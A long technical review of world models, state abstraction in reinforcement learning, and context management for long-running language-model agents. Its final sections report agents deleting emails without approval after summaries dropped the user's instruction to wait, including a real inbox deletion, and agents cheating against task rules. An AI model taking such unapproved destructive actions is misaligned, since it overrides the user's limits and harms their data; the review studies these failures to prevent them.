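### How much the theorem proves

The assumption that the agent is good at every goal up to depth n is strong. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can keep a fixed failure rate as goals get deeper without limit, at least if it makes no random choices and looks only at the present state and the goal. For example, an agent that is 1% less reliable than the best one at each sub-goal has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of completing 500 sub-goals. So the idea that a poor agent must have an almost perfect world model if its goals are deep enough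 may describe few real agents.

Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time instead. They give examples from web tasks, where success may depend on logging in or submitting a checkout form, and mistakes elsewhere may not matter. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, their error bound is about 0.04, tighter than the original theorem's 0.07, but at that failure rate it never falls below about 0.03, however large n becomes. Their procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so testers can use it to check whether an agent understands a step they already understand, but not to discover how an unfamiliar step works.

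A more basic limit is that the theorem proves only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it, as Richens and colleagues state explicitly. Imagine an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal. The investigator could work out the transition probabilities from it, even though looking up an action involves no forecasting.

Extracting the model could also take a lot of work. In their 20-state world there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. Checking each with up to 50 questions would take up to 100,000 questions, though a smarter search could reduce that to about 12,000. A kitchen has far more states than anyone can list, and an ordinary household robot may not understand a request to drop a cup at least 15 times out of 50. The authors leave larger-scale methods to future research and hope these will help people check the plans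 of capable agents.

Another simplification is that the world doesn't change. A builder's prices and an insurer's rules do change, and an agent that has learned the old probabilities may be confidently wrong about the new ones. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt found that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed world.

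The theorem mostly does not apply to Brooks's robots. Nobody could give his robot Allen an arbitrary goal with a hundred parts, and Brooks wrote that what looked like goal-directed behaviour came from simpler behaviours that had no goals. A robot vacuum that turns when it hits a wall may not need a model of the room. But the theorem does count against the more ambitious hope that a model-free agent could become good at long and varied tasks without learning how its world works.

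### Do sequence predictors learn the rules?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to achieve goals, so the theorem doesn't establish what they must learn. Researchers have studied what such models learn by training small networks on sequences whose rules are known exactly. They often use Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The network is given only lists of moves, and researchers then test whether they can work out the position of the tiles from its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the moves.

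Several studies have found the board in a network's activations, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how trained networks handle a new task. They briefly trained each network further on invented data that gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1. A network that uses the board for this task should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should be able to give different labels to different boards.

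In their most striking test, they trained a network with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search instead found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

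Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for opposite sides of the solar system, and even after training, the network had only a rough map of space. It therefore couldn't measure distance well and had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

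Liu and colleagues first gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's whole path and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Under the laws of motion, the next position depends only on the last two if the time between positions is short enough, so the longer history had mainly let the network predict the path without learning those laws.

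This shows that a general-purpose design can learn the right kind of model, which the earlier results had put in doubt. But the researchers already knew Newton's law and could choose a limit on history that suited it. Someone studying an unfamiliar system wouldn't know how much history to remove. The test data were also simpler, with one planet and a fixed sun.

The results for games and navigation were also mixed. In the navigation test of Vafa and colleagues, networks were given instructions to move left, move right or stay put along a line of up to five positions. All five types of network produced only legal moves on the longest line, but as the line grew they became worse at treating sequences that ended in the same position alike, and the transformer did worst. In Othello, about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. But the transformer trained on millions of games was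 no better at giving the same board the same label than one with no Othello training (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Other designs improved on the first measure with training. These were all small networks trained on one kind of data, so the scores are weak evidence about a large language model whose training data also included the rules of Othello and a physics textbook.

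The mistakes suggest that the networks had learned only enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all their original training required. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. This fits well with the theorem, since the networks had practised one narrow task and the theorem is about agents that succeed at many. A network that only has to name a legal move doesn't need to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves, but it does if it also has to work out who is winning.

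## Choosing what to keep and what to discard

Like the Othello networks, any system that shortens a transcript or reduces a camera image to a few numbers treats some different situations as the same. Its builder needs to know which differences it can safely ignore. Much of the theory on this comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each detailed situation s to an abstract one, φ(s). Two situations merge if φ maps them to the same abstract one. The agent sees only φ(s), so it has to follow the same rule in every situation that φ merges. In Abel's example, an agent walks down a wide, empty hallway towards an exit at the far end. Its position has two coordinates, but only the distance to the exit affects what it should do. If the hallway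 is 4 squares wide and 10 long, a φ that keeps only the distance reduces 40 situations to 10.

### When two situations can safely merge

The strictest common test is bisimulation. Two situations s₁ and s₂ pass it if every action a gives the same reward R in both, and the same chance of reaching each merged group G:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot washing dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes what the robot sees, but not its rewards or what its actions do to the dishes, so the robot can ignore the wallpaper.

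For a fuller example, suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door. There are eight possible situations, depending on whether the robot is at the door, whether it has a parcel and whether the corridor light is on. The robot has two actions. "Drive" takes it to the other place 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. "Transfer" loads a parcel at the depot if the robot has none, and hands the parcel over at the door if it has one. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each handover and none otherwise. At each step, the light has an 80% chance of staying as it is, whatever the robot does.

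Ignoring the light passes the test. Suppose the robot is at the depot with a parcel and drives. If the light was on, the robot has a 72% chance of ending up at the door with the light on and an 18% chance of ending up there with it off. If the light was off, these two figures swap. Either way, the chance of reaching the group "at the door with a parcel" is 90%, and the rewards are the same. The other action and the other pairs also pass, so the eight situations become four.

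Ignoring the parcel fails, even though no action at the depot earns a reward whether or not the robot has one. Driving takes a loaded robot to the door with its parcel 90% of the time, but an empty robot never gets there with one. Merging the loaded and empty situations at the door as well would remove this difference, but "transfer" earns 1 there with a parcel and 0 without. The robot therefore has to keep track of the parcel at the depot because of a reward it can earn only later.

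If the robot's camera works badly in the dark, so that driving succeeds only 60% of the time, bisimulation no longer allows the lit and dark situations to be merged. Yet the robot would lose nothing by ignoring the light, because a failed attempt leaves it no worse off than waiting, so it should drive anyway. Abel describes looser tests from a framework that Li, Walsh and Littman published in 2006. One merges situations if their actions have the same long-term values, and a looser one merges them if they have the same best action. A robot that uses the looser one could act perfectly and still forecast delivery times badly, since driving in the dark takes longer. A description that is good enough for choosing actions may therefore be too coarse for a world model.

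### How much an imperfect merge can cost

Exact matches are rare outside small examples. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016), Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman built a random world of 100 situations and found that exact merging removed none of them. They therefore studied what happens when an agent merges situations that are only similar.

Their main test compares action values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that, for every action, the values in any two merged situations differ by at most ε. The agent then finds the best policy for the simplified problem and uses it in the real one. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses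 at most

V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V* is the value of acting as well as possible, and V^φ is the value of using the simplified policy. The proof shows that merging shifts each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may therefore choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to twice that amount, because the values of both actions may have shifted. It could make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

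| γ | Highest possible total | Largest loss if ε = 0.001 | Largest loss if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 200, so the bound is uninformative |

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, for example, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. The same tolerance guarantees nothing for an agent that looks much further ahead.

These are worst cases, and actual losses can be far smaller. In a simulated taxi task with γ = 0.95, Abel and colleagues could merge situations without losing any reward until ε reached about 0.025. At that tolerance, the bound allows a loss of 20, which is all the reward available. Above it, performance fell sharply, because a taxi that loses track of one essential fact can't complete the trip or earn any reward. In the random world, which had many nearly optimal policies, the loss grew gradually.

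In practice, the builder needs to know the action values, which normally means solving the task first, as the researchers did in their experiments. Comparing immediate rewards and transition probabilities instead avoids this but gives a much weaker guarantee. Abel reports that other researchers later found a mistake in the original proof for this case and improved the bound. With 100 merged groups, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.001, even the improved bound allows a loss of 18, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 10.

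Abel wants an abstraction to be easy to find, to make decisions faster and to preserve nearly optimal behaviour. Any two are trivial to achieve. An agent can merge all situations into one, which is easy and makes decisions very fast, or merge none, which is easy and preserves the best behaviour. It can also solve the task first and then group situations by their best action. This gives a small and lossless description, but only after the agent has done the work the description was supposed to save.

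Theorists are still extending these guarantees. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers total reward and average reward per step, which suit agents whose later rewards matter as much as early ones. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss when φ maps an unlimited number of situations to a finite set, and links smaller sets to success on problems larger than those in training.

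### From situations to histories

Most agents can't see their true situation, so they have to merge histories instead. A good memory is a summary z of the history h that predicts the next reward r and observation o as well as the whole history does, whatever action the agent takes:

P(rₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P(rₜ, oₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

The agent also has to be able to update the summary without going back to the full history:

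zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a courier hears a door code in the morning and needs it in the afternoon. A summary without the code may predict the next hour perfectly, but it will fail in the afternoon because f can't recover the missing code. The code therefore has to stay in z until then.

Zhang and colleagues use "causal states" to mean the coarsest groups of histories that give the same predictions about everything the agent will observe. These states may still keep more information than the agent needs. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, point out that a self-driving car trained to reproduce what its camera records uses capacity on the leaves of nearby trees as well as on traffic lights. They instead train a latent state to predict rewards and the next latent state. A second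 network, which receives the full history, is trained to predict that next state more accurately. If it succeeds, the latent state has lost useful information, and training pushes it to keep more.

This alone doesn't remove the leaves, because a latent state that kept everything would also pass. Freed and colleagues therefore limit how much information the state can hold. On control tasks with distracting images, their agent had the highest average score of the methods they compared. On a more realistic set of robot tasks, it did about as well as a leading rival while using less than a third as many learned parameters.

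### Remembering for a decision

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies a looser test to histories. For a given question, histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if a single action is within ε of the best for each of them. Suppose the claimant with the flooded kitchen asks whether repairs can start. A history in which the surveyor has visited can share a state with one in which the insurer waived the survey, because the answer is yes in both. Two almost identical histories need separate states if the surveyor visited in one and postponed the visit in the other.

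Finding the best grouping for a fixed number of memory states is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Checking histories in pairs isn't enough to show that a larger group can share one state. Suppose actions A and B suit one history, B and C suit another, and A and C suit a third. Any two of these histories share a suitable action, but no action suits all three.

The paper's system, DeMem, separates histories only when the data show that they need different actions. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, it recovered 83% of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 66% for retrieval based on similar descriptions. The final scores were closer. With one language model, DeMem scored 0.911 and the best rival 0.888, and each score varied by about 0.04 between runs. DeMem was clearly better than plain retrieval at choosing evidence, but its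 lead over the best existing system is less certain.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether an agent could still do its job with a short state in place of its history. An ordinary Python program updated the state at each step, and a language model wrote and revised candidate programs in an evolutionary search. To qualify, a program had to preserve at least 90% of the success rate the same agent achieved with its full history, and use fewer tokens than the program the search started from.

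In one group of simulated household tasks, the agent had to find an object and put it somewhere. The program kept the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target's location, what the agent was holding and which part of the task it had reached, and discarded the rest of the text. The agent's average input fell from 281 tokens per step to 82, and its success rate fell from 100% to 96%.

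Other tasks left little to discard. When the agent had to move two objects, the program cut the input by only 7%, and for experiments about forces, the state was 5% longer than the full history. Both programs kept something close to a list of recent events. Across all ten groups of tasks, the average success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with full history, which could easily be chance. The histories were short, and the reductions should grow with longer tasks. In one long navigation task, the program cut the input by 95%. A builder can read these programs and see what they drop, but each group of tasks needed its own search.

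### Treating many actions as one

An agent can also simplify time by treating a sequence of actions as a single action, called an option. An option specifies where the agent may start it, how the agent acts while it runs and when it stops. The delivery robot could have an option called "deliver", in which it loads a parcel, drives to the door and hands the parcel over. This takes 3.1 steps on average, and with γ = 0.9, the reward is worth about 0.80 at the start. A planner can use these figures without simulating each step.

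Ten deliveries, including the drives back, take about 42 steps. With two possible actions at each step, a planner that searched every sequence would have more than four trillion to consider. If it chose only between "deliver" and "return", it would make 20 choices and have about a million sequences to consider, but it would have fewer chances to change course. If "deliver" ends only after a handover and the customer cancels while the robot is driving, the robot delivers the parcel anyway. The builder can avoid this by making a cancellation end "deliver" too.

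*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) presents a method that simplifies situations and actions together, because actions with the same function can have different names in different situations. A walker moves forward by swinging the right leg when the left foot is on the ground, and by swinging the left leg at the next step. Merging situations alone misses this similarity.

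Language-model agents also use abstraction over time. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) describes Context-Folding, a method in which an agent works on a subtask in a separate branch. When the agent finishes, it removes the intermediate steps from its working history and keeps a summary of the outcome.

### Size against accuracy

Colaco and Lahjouji treat all such methods as one problem from information theory, called rate-distortion. The builder sets a limit on the size of the memory, and the method tries to minimise the average loss within it. Some loss is unavoidable if the memory is too small. Suppose a question has N possible answers, the memory holds B bits, and someone who knows only the question is uncertain by H bits. The chance of a wrong answer is then at least

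(H − B − 1) / log₂ N

If an agent must remember which of 1,024 equally likely booking references belongs to a customer, H is 10 bits. With only 4 bits of memory, the formula gives an error rate of at least 50%. The actual rate is over 98%, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 possibilities. But 4 bits would be more than enough to remember whether the customer had paid.

An agent's summary is usually written before the question is known, so it has to divide its space among many possible questions. A search made afterwards can concentrate on the question that was asked. Colaco and Lahjouji therefore put particular weight on whether a system can recover what it has dropped. An agent can retrieve a missing detail if it keeps the original transcript in an archive, but not if it overwrites the transcript with a summary.

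The best level of detail can also change as an agent learns. Rosas shows that the error in its estimates of future reward is at most the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.05. If the learning error starts at 0.5, it dominates, and a more detailed description would help little. Once it has fallen to 0.05, each error contributes up to 0.5 to the total, and it is time to add detail. Rosas tested this rule only on small problems whose situations a computer can list in full.

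In a working product, the abstraction may take any of four common forms, and each tends to fail differently.

| Form | What it keeps | What it discards | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The main events and conclusions | Exact wording, figures and details that seemed minor | The agent gets a detail wrong, and repeated summaries add further errors |
| Retrieved note | A fact or passage that matches the search | The surrounding context and every note the search misses | The agent asks again, or acts on a fact without its exceptions |
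| Learned procedure | Steps that worked before | Failed attempts and the conditions that made the steps work | The agent repeats the steps in a case that only looks similar |
| Latent state | Features that helped with prediction in training | Features that made little difference to the training objective | Forecasts go wrong in a new task, with no readable entry to inspect |

### A warning that matters once in 1,000 steps

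An abstraction is good or bad only relative to the objective used to judge it. Suppose that at one step in every 1,000, the delivery robot's building sends a warning that the lift shaft is open. If the robot misses the warning, it falls, which counts as a loss of 10,000 units. A memory that always records "no warning" is 99.9% accurate, but its average loss is 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 units per step.

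A second memory never misses the warning but makes ten minor mistakes in the same 1,000 steps, each adding 1 unit of loss. Its accuracy is only 99.0%, but its average loss is 0.01 units per step, a thousand times smaller than the first memory's, so a builder who chose between them on accuracy would pick the wrong one.

Exact bisimulation would keep the warning if the rewards included a penalty for falling, because driving leads to very different results in histories with and without the warning. The practical tests are less strict. The rule Chittepu and colleagues used accepts any program that preserves 90% of the agent's average success, so a failure in one task out of 1,000 would make almost no difference. They also evaluated each group on only 12 to 47 new tasks, so such a case would probably not appear. DeMem evaluates a merge by its worst case, but it can't learn to separate histories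 with a warning from those without one if its data contain no warnings.

Predicting an agent's observations well isn't enough to decide what it should keep, either. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) studies merging histories that an agent with limited memory can't tell apart. One test case is the Tiger problem, in which an agent can listen for a tiger or open one of two doors. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. Because the penalty depends on the tiger's location, which the agent never observes directly, Nixon's bound on the value lost by merging becomes uninformative.

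A builder can reduce the danger by scoring mistakes by how serious their consequences are and by adding rare warnings to the tests. If warnings arrive independently at one step in 1,000, a random test of 500 steps has a 61% chance of containing none. A test needs about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The builder can also have the system copy every safety warning word for word into the agent's working state and keep it there until someone clears it. An archive of the full history is a weaker safeguard, because it helps only if the robot searches it before driving into the lift.

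## Continuing one long task beyond the context window

An agent that works for hours gathers more text than its context window can hold. A builder can choose a model with a bigger window, remove old material or store it outside the window. A bigger window only postpones deciding what to remove, and it has its own drawbacks.

### Why a bigger window is not enough

At each step, a transformer processes the context through attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. The computation for attention grows with the square of the context's length, so a context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. *Akashic* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures in which the wait for the first token of a reply grows from seconds at about 128,000 tokens to around a minute at one million. At a minute per step, an agent taking 200 steps would spend more than three hours waiting,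 although caching can shorten this.

Models may also recall details less reliably as the window fills, which researchers call context rot. The content of the window seems to matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small open models for the code. One model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was up to 32,000 tokens of random words, numbers or repeated sentences. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text was similar sentences about secret codes.

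Sentences that gave a different code for the same river did most of the damage. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time without such a rival and only 25% to 52% with at least one. The formula for attention suggests why. If the evidence has a relevance score s* and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the share of attention on the evidence is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

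If the evidence scores 12 and 30,000 irrelevant tokens each score 0, the evidence still gets 84% of the attention. Adding two near-copies that each score 11.5 cuts this to 42%. The builder's first estimate, which the second replaced, may therefore do more harm to the insurer's assistant's work than a hundred pages of policy wording.

Larger models seem to tolerate irrelevant text well. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which irrelevant puzzles lengthened the prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the real puzzles fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither fall was statistically significant. However, the test didn't require the models to find one fact among competing facts.

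Other estimates are much higher. *Slipstream* (2026) cites an earlier study in which longer inputs lowered performance by 13.9% to 85%, even though all the relevant information was still present. The study also tested hiding the added text from the model's attention, which left a gap where the text had been, and still found losses of at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Liu disputes that this second result measures the effect of length. On the code-finding task, hiding the text lowered the score by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible didn't lower the score at all, so the gap itself may have caused the losses. This objection doesn't apply to the losses of 13.9% to 85%, because the model could see the added text in those tests. Liu also found that about 4,000 tokens of blank padding lowered one small model's score on multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36%, so length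 may harm reasoning even where it doesn't harm recall.

A further problem for agents is that their context fills with their own failed attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models searching for answers to difficult questions. The agents often gave up, or offered an answer that was wrong and that they were unsure of, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, one model, GLM-4.7, did so in 58.2% of its attempts. Prompting it to keep searching reduced this only to 57.8%. These failures became more common as unsuccessful searches accumulated, even among attempts of similar length.

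### Clearing old tool results

The least drastic way to free space in the context window is to delete the results of old tool calls, such as the text of a file the agent read an hour ago. Software replaces each result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the agent can see that it read the file and can read it again. By default, Anthropic's version starts clearing at 100,000 tokens and keeps the results of the three most recent tool calls.

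Clearing needs no extra model call, but it changes an early part of the prompt, so the cached copy no longer matches and the server has to process that text again. Anthropic therefore lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time. An agent that needs a cleared result again may have to repeat a slow or expensive call, and it may be unable to recover a price that has since changed or a file the user uploaded once. Clearing also works badly for agents that have to compare passages from several documents side by side.

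### Compaction

Compaction goes further, because the summary replaces the whole history, including the user's messages and the agent's reasoning. The agent usually pauses while a model writes the summary. Anthropic's default trigger is 150,000 tokens, while many agent programs wait until the window is 90% to 95% full. The system in *CompactionRL* (2026) also keeps a short stretch of recent history word for word. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that without this recent history, coding agents spend time rediscovering what they had just learned.

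Summarizing requires a model call over the full history, and exact wording and minor figures tend to be lost. How many tokens it saves depends on the text. Dense code, for example, may only shrink from 1,000 tokens to 900, so the call saves almost nothing.

A summary can also lead the agent to overestimate its progress. "Exported the spreadsheet" might mean that the agent gave the command or that it saw the saved file. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that operates ordinary computer programs and prompts its summariser to distinguish actions issued, effects observed and unconfirmed claims of completion. The summaries also leave out old screen coordinates, since a button may have moved.

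### Notes and helper agents

An agent can save information before it leaves the context window by writing notes to an external file. The model usually decides when to do this, and Anthropic's memory tool adds an instruction to check the notes before starting work. Each read or write requires a tool call. The notes preserve exactly what the agent wrote, but they can't restore anything it left out because it seemed unimportant at the time. They also remain after the session ends, which makes them a form of persistent memory.

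The most thorough way to keep material out of the main agent's context window is to give part of the task to a helper agent with its own window. The helper might read 50 web pages and return only one paragraph. The main agent decides when to call the helper. Running the helper takes extra computation, and the main agent never sees anything the helper leaves out of its report.

Splitting work between agents can be useful even when the context window has plenty of space left. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, recommends that a separate agent check finished work against a stated goal, because the agent that did the work still has all its assumptions in its context.

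### A research agent with eight documents

*Context engineering* (Isabella He, Anthropic, 2026) gives a worked example with complete logs. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to read four documents and record a note, read four more and record a second note, then write a comparison of eight species used in research on ageing. The eight documents totalled about 329,000 tokens.

The table adds up the input tokens at every logged step, including an estimate for each model call that wrote a summary. The totals don't translate directly into cost, because cached tokens are cheaper.

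| Run | Largest context reported | Total input processed | Second note |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 335,279 | About 1,003,000 | Recorded |
| Compaction | 169,164 | About 690,000 | Never recorded |
| Clearing | 173,137 | About 1,017,000 | Recorded on the third attempt |
| Compaction, clearing and notes | 169,938 | About 690,000 | Written after compaction |

Without context management, the agent finished in five steps. File contents made up 96% of its final context, and the agent had already taken notes on them. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped after the third step.

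The compaction run had a trigger of 180,000 tokens. The second batch of documents pushed the context from 169,164 tokens to about 333,000, and the model then replaced everything with a summary of 2,783 tokens. The reported peak leaves out those 333,000 tokens, although the model had to read them to write the summary. On a 200,000-token window, this trigger would have come too late. A builder has to leave enough room below the limit for the largest batch of results that can arrive at once.

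The summary correctly described the second note as "NOT YET RECORDED". The agent then made two searches that returned almost nothing and wrote its final answer without recording the note. Compaction preserved the information, but the agent failed to act on it. The program logged the run as "completed" because it checks only whether the agent hit the context limit, so a test of continuity should check each required step.

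The example also checked the summary for six facts. The summary contained all three central ones, such as the worm *C. elegans* living about 18 days, and none of the three obscure ones, such as a statistic from an appendix table. The first result is weaker than it looks because the program only searched for "18", "60" and "killifish", and almost any summary of this task would include the name of a species. The second result is more convincing because the three obscure figures appeared nowhere in the summary.

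The clearing run recorded two empty notes before it recorded one with content. Clearing probably didn't cause this, because the context still held about 169,000 tokens, enough for all four documents from the second batch. (The example's tally lists only one document as remaining, but that can't be right with so large a context.) The limit of 4,096 tokens on each reply is a more likely cause. The successful note added roughly 3,000 to 3,800 tokens, so slightly longer attempts could have reached the limit and left the note blank, though the logs don't confirm this. The note-taking tool made the problem worse by accepting the blank notes and confirming that it had recorded them. The two failed attempts used about 338,000 input tokens, which cancelled out the saving from clearing.

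In the memory test, an agent read four documents covering four of eight species, then saved a file of notes of about 3,000 tokens. In a second session, it had to compare all eight species. With the file, it read only the four remaining documents and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens, compared with 333,977 when it had no file and read all eight. However, the agent with the file had the full text for only four species and relied on its notes for the other four.

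The combined run used all three methods. The agent saved its first note to a file before compaction and read it back afterwards. The second note is more doubtful because the agent wrote it after compaction without rereading the second batch. It must have relied on the 2,839-token summary and whatever the model already knew about the animals. A later session would find two similar files, with nothing to show that one came from the documents and the other from a summary of them. Recording the source of each note would avoid this, as would making the agent write the note before compaction can start.

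### How much these methods help

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported in September 2025 that clearing improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, or by 39% when combined with the memory tool. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the context window. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, so the size of the gains is hard to interpret.

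Xia and colleagues published fuller results in June 2026. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of search questions and the average number of tool calls per BrowseComp question.

| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 54.4% | 21.7 | 51.8% | 27.7 |
| Clearing all but the latest three turns | 60.1% | 40.5 | 59.9% | 50.3 |
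| Compaction at a set length | 59.3% | 57.7 | 60.4% | 62.8 |
| Clearing and compaction | 62.9% | 46.8 | 60.2% | 50.1 |
| Helper agents | 64.9% | 57.4 | 57.5% | 65.8 |

Clearing raised accuracy by a relative 10% for Qwen3.5 and 16% for GLM-4.7. These gains are well below Anthropic's 29%, but the tasks were different. Helper agents were the best method for Qwen3.5, the stronger model, but the worst for GLM-4.7, perhaps because the method depends on how well the main agent chooses what to delegate.

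Much of the gain came from extra searching. The agents gave up less often and made about twice as many tool calls, though some reached the limit of 100 turns without answering. On one of the three sets, running the unmanaged agent several times and taking the most common confident answer matched or beat the best of these methods with the same number of calls.

Results on longer projects are less encouraging. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested five forms of compaction on tasks such as rebuilding a program from scratch. None clearly beat an ordinary summary by the agent's own model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when a cheaper model wrote the summaries. Claude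 Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss with the same summariser, so builders should test the exact combination of models they plan to use.

Losing earlier context does less harm in these tasks because the agent's work is in files that it can read again. An instruction from the user often exists only in the conversation, so the agent may be unable to recover it.

### How a vital instruction disappears

Du illustrates what he calls summarization drift with a user who tells an agent on the first day, "Never call the production database directly." The instruction may survive the first summary, but it takes up space and is irrelevant to most of the work. The next summary condenses the first one together with newer events, and by the third the instruction may be gone. Later summaries can't restore it, because the model that writes them never sees the original conversation. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out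 that after such errors the agent carries on with no sign that anything is missing.

Salle and colleagues measured this on a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt explicitly asked the models to include constraints that should persist. About 36% of the rules remained in the tenth summary, compared with the 3% or so expected if each summary had independently kept a rule with the same probability as the first. This is probably because some models copy rules consistently and others drop them at once. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The lost rules don't explain the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first compaction.

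They also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can see a half-built feature in the code, but not a promise to leave a file untouched.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* that such losses can change what an agent does. They gave an agent an inbox and asked it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions when sent a message such as "continue", and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. The experiment followed a reported incident in which an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, even though she had told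 it to confirm before acting.

In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models and a harder test, which placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. Calling the instruction important, repeating it and giving it later all helped, but summaries could still omit it.

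### Keeping the instruction

The best-tested protection is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which software then attached to each new summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, agents with the list followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54%, close to guessing, for agents with only the summary. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. A working product would also need to remove instructions from the list when the user changes their mind.

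Probe questions can catch other losses before the summary replaces the history. Software can give the summary to a separate model and ask, "May the agent delete emails?" or "Which notes are still missing?" If the answers are wrong, the system can write a new summary while the full text is still in the window. The questions should test meaning rather than the presence of a word, since a summary could contain "delete" and still omit the need for approval.

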